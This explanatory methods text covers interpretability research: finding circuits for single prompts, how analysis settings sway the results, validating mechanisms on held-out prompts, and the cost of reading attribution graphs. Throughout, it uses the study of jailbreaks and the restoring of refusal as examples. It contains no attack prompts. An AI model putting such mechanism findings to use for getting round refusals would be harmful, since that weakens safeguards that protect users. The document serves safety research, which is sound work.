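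Rewording a prompt is one way to repeat a trace, and the result can depend heavily on the wording. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2025) looks for the circuit a model uses to answer one particular question, working with the model's own connections rather than a replacement model. The attribution method EAP-IG does poorly with a single prompt. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, with circuits limited to 1,000 of the model's 32,491 connections, those for single prompts recovered less than half of the model's performance on average, while a circuit for the whole dataset recovered about 65%. Wu and Barez attribute the poor single-prompt results to noise in the gradients, which averaging over many prompts reduces, and to EAP-IG scoring each connection without considering how connections combine.

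Their solution, called Best-of-N sampling, doesn't average the wordings. It has three steps:

1. Collect paraphrases of the question, nine in the main experiments.
2. Find a circuit on each of the ten versions.
3. Test all ten circuits on the original question and keep the one that reproduces the model's performance best.

They also replaced the usual, unstable faithfulness score with

$$\text{NDF} = 1 - \min\left(\left|\frac{L(M) - L(C)}{L(M) - L(M')}\right|,\, 1\right)$$

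where $L(M)$ is the full model's performance on the question, $L(C)$ is the circuit's, and $L(M')$ is the full model's performance on the control version. In one marketing question, these values were −0.04, 0.10 and −0.16. The circuit did better than the model it was supposed to explain, and the usual score was 2.15. The new score is 0, because the circuit missed the model's performance by more than the whole gap between the question and its control.

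On questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Best-of-N found circuits with 1.3% of the connections in a small Llama model that scored 0.6 on average. Circuits found using only the original question needed 51.7% of the connections to reach the same score. Averaging the scores over all ten versions of the question did no better than using the original alone, perhaps because averaging plays down connections that matter only for the original wording.

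The method uses paraphrases to generate candidate explanations of how the model answers one question. It doesn't estimate how the model handles the paraphrases, and keeping the best of ten results hides how the other nine did. With ten attempts, a circuit might also reproduce the answer by luck. Wu and Barez checked this on one randomly chosen prompt and found 66 connections that appeared in every circuit they compared, each with a budget of 500 connections. This suggests a common core, but one prompt is weak evidence, and the "paraphrases" in that task were other prompts from the dataset.

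All ten scores are more useful than the best one alone for studying variation. If a circuit for one wording explains the model poorly and a circuit for another explains it well, the likely reason is noise in the search, so researchers should try several wordings before concluding that a prompt has an unusual mechanism.

### Choosing the settings

The choice of analysis settings can matter even more than the choice of prompts. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) examined whether two competent analysts would put compatible statements in the documentation that EU law requires for high-risk AI systems. Mahale searched for the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 Small under 15,840 combinations of settings, all from published software. The settings included how connections were ablated, how circuits were scored and the threshold for circuit size. A fixed program then turned each circuit into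 a short statement about which layers the behaviour mostly depends on and how widely the circuit is spread.

Two combinations chosen at random produced different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, from 41.1% of the combinations that gave a result, placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the second most common, from 28.5%, placed it in the late layers. Part of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size, but when Mahale dropped size from the statements and compared only circuits of the same size, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed.

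Using the same sample of prompts would reduce the disagreement by only about 0.1 percentage points, whereas using the same score to judge circuits would reduce it by about 14. The study covered one very uniform task, with two prompt variants and five samples, so it doesn't justify worrying less about prompts in safety research. It does support fixing the settings before tracing and repeating at least part of the analysis under a second defensible set. If two groups find different circuits for refusal, the cause may be their settings rather than their prompts.

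Mahale also reports that 52.3% of the combinations gave no circuit that met the threshold, with failure rates ranging from 0.3% to 77.9% depending on the score. As a result, one score supplied 52% of the surviving results although it made up only a quarter of the design. Without these figures, readers could not tell that the results lean towards that score. A paper on attribution graphs could similarly report the share of unreadable graphs for each type of attack.

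### From clusters to a confirmed claim

The researcher can then cluster the graphs and read a representative one from each cluster, as Franco and colleagues did for circuits, instead of reading the most striking graphs. A small sample can miss rare mechanisms. In 80 random prompts, a mechanism that operates in 10% of the class will appear about eight times, enough to form a cluster, while one that operates in 2% will appear once or twice, if at all.

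Rai and colleagues stress that clusters are only hypotheses until a transfer test shows whether the differences between them affect the model's behaviour. For jailbreaks, a researcher could test whether changes that restore refusal in one cluster also restore it in another.

The last step is to test the hypothesis on prompts that were not used to form it. Suppose a researcher looks at 20 groups of features, all unrelated to whether a jailbreak succeeds, and each has a 5% chance of appearing to matter. The chance that at least one appears to matter is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. If the researcher then tests only one that appeared to matter on new prompts, it has a 5% chance of appearing to matter again.

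If a claim is meant to cover new templates or attack types, the new prompts should come from ones the researcher didn't use earlier. Otherwise the test shows only that the result holds for new requests in familiar wording. Kirch and colleagues' probes, for example, lost much of their accuracy on unfamiliar attack types.

The researcher should write down in advance a prediction that could fail, such as "Restoring these features brings back the refusal in at least half of the role-play jailbreaks." Mahale fixed the thresholds and the analysis plan before the main run and drafted an abstract for each of the two possible outcomes. Few interpretability studies will need to go that far, but a written prediction makes it hard to redefine the mechanism afterwards to fit awkward cases.

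### What this costs

The main obstacle has been the time it takes to read the graphs. Patel, Zhang and Hu estimate that annotating a graph fully by hand takes one to two hours, so the 320 prompts in the example would take 320 to 640 hours, or 8 to 16 weeks of full-time work. This is probably why the 2025 studies published only a few graphs each.

Newer methods need far less time. Franco and colleagues' method runs the model only once per prompt. Its circuits are also much smaller than those from an earlier version, averaging 215 connections per prompt instead of 7,086 for indirect object identification in Gemma-2 2B. Even 215 connections per prompt are too many for a person to read across hundreds of prompts, so automated grouping and labelling, such as the pipeline that Arora and colleagues built, matters as much as faster tracing. At the five cents per graph that Patel, Zhang and Hu report,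 annotating 320 graphs would cost $16.

Automated labels contain mistakes, which can distort an estimate badly when the mechanism is rare. If an automated reader recognises a fraction $s$ of the real cases and wrongly reports the mechanism in a fraction $f$ of the others, and it reports the mechanism in a fraction $q$ of all graphs, the true prevalence is

$$p = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

Suppose a detector reports the mechanism in 12% of graphs. If it recognises 80% of real cases and wrongly reports the mechanism in 10% of graphs that lack it, the true prevalence is about 3%. With a false-alarm rate of 8%, the prevalence would be nearly 6%, so the researcher needs a fairly precise estimate of that rate.

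One sensible approach is to trace and label all the prompts automatically, and have a person read a random subset of the graphs without seeing the automatic labels. Reading forty graphs would take one to two weeks and would be enough to catch a badly unreliable labeller. Forty is too few to measure a low false-alarm rate precisely, so claims about rare mechanisms would need more reading. Tracing more prompts also doesn't fix a poor sampling frame, since ten thousand graphs from ten templates are still evidence about only those ten templates.

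### What a paper should report about its prompts

Much of this takes only a few sentences or a table, and a study that traced a single prompt can report most of it too:

- the prompt class the claim is about, and the list from which the researchers drew the prompts;
- how they chose the prompts, and how many they tried, traced and could read;
- the result for each stratum, with the number of prompts, the weight and an interval;
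- the number of templates, and the effective sample size if several prompts share one;
- the rule for deciding that a mechanism is present, and whether a person or a program applied it;
- the settings of the tracing method, and whether the conclusion survives a different reasonable choice;
- which prompts suggested the hypothesis and which ones tested it;
- the outcome for every prompt, including those where the explanation failed.
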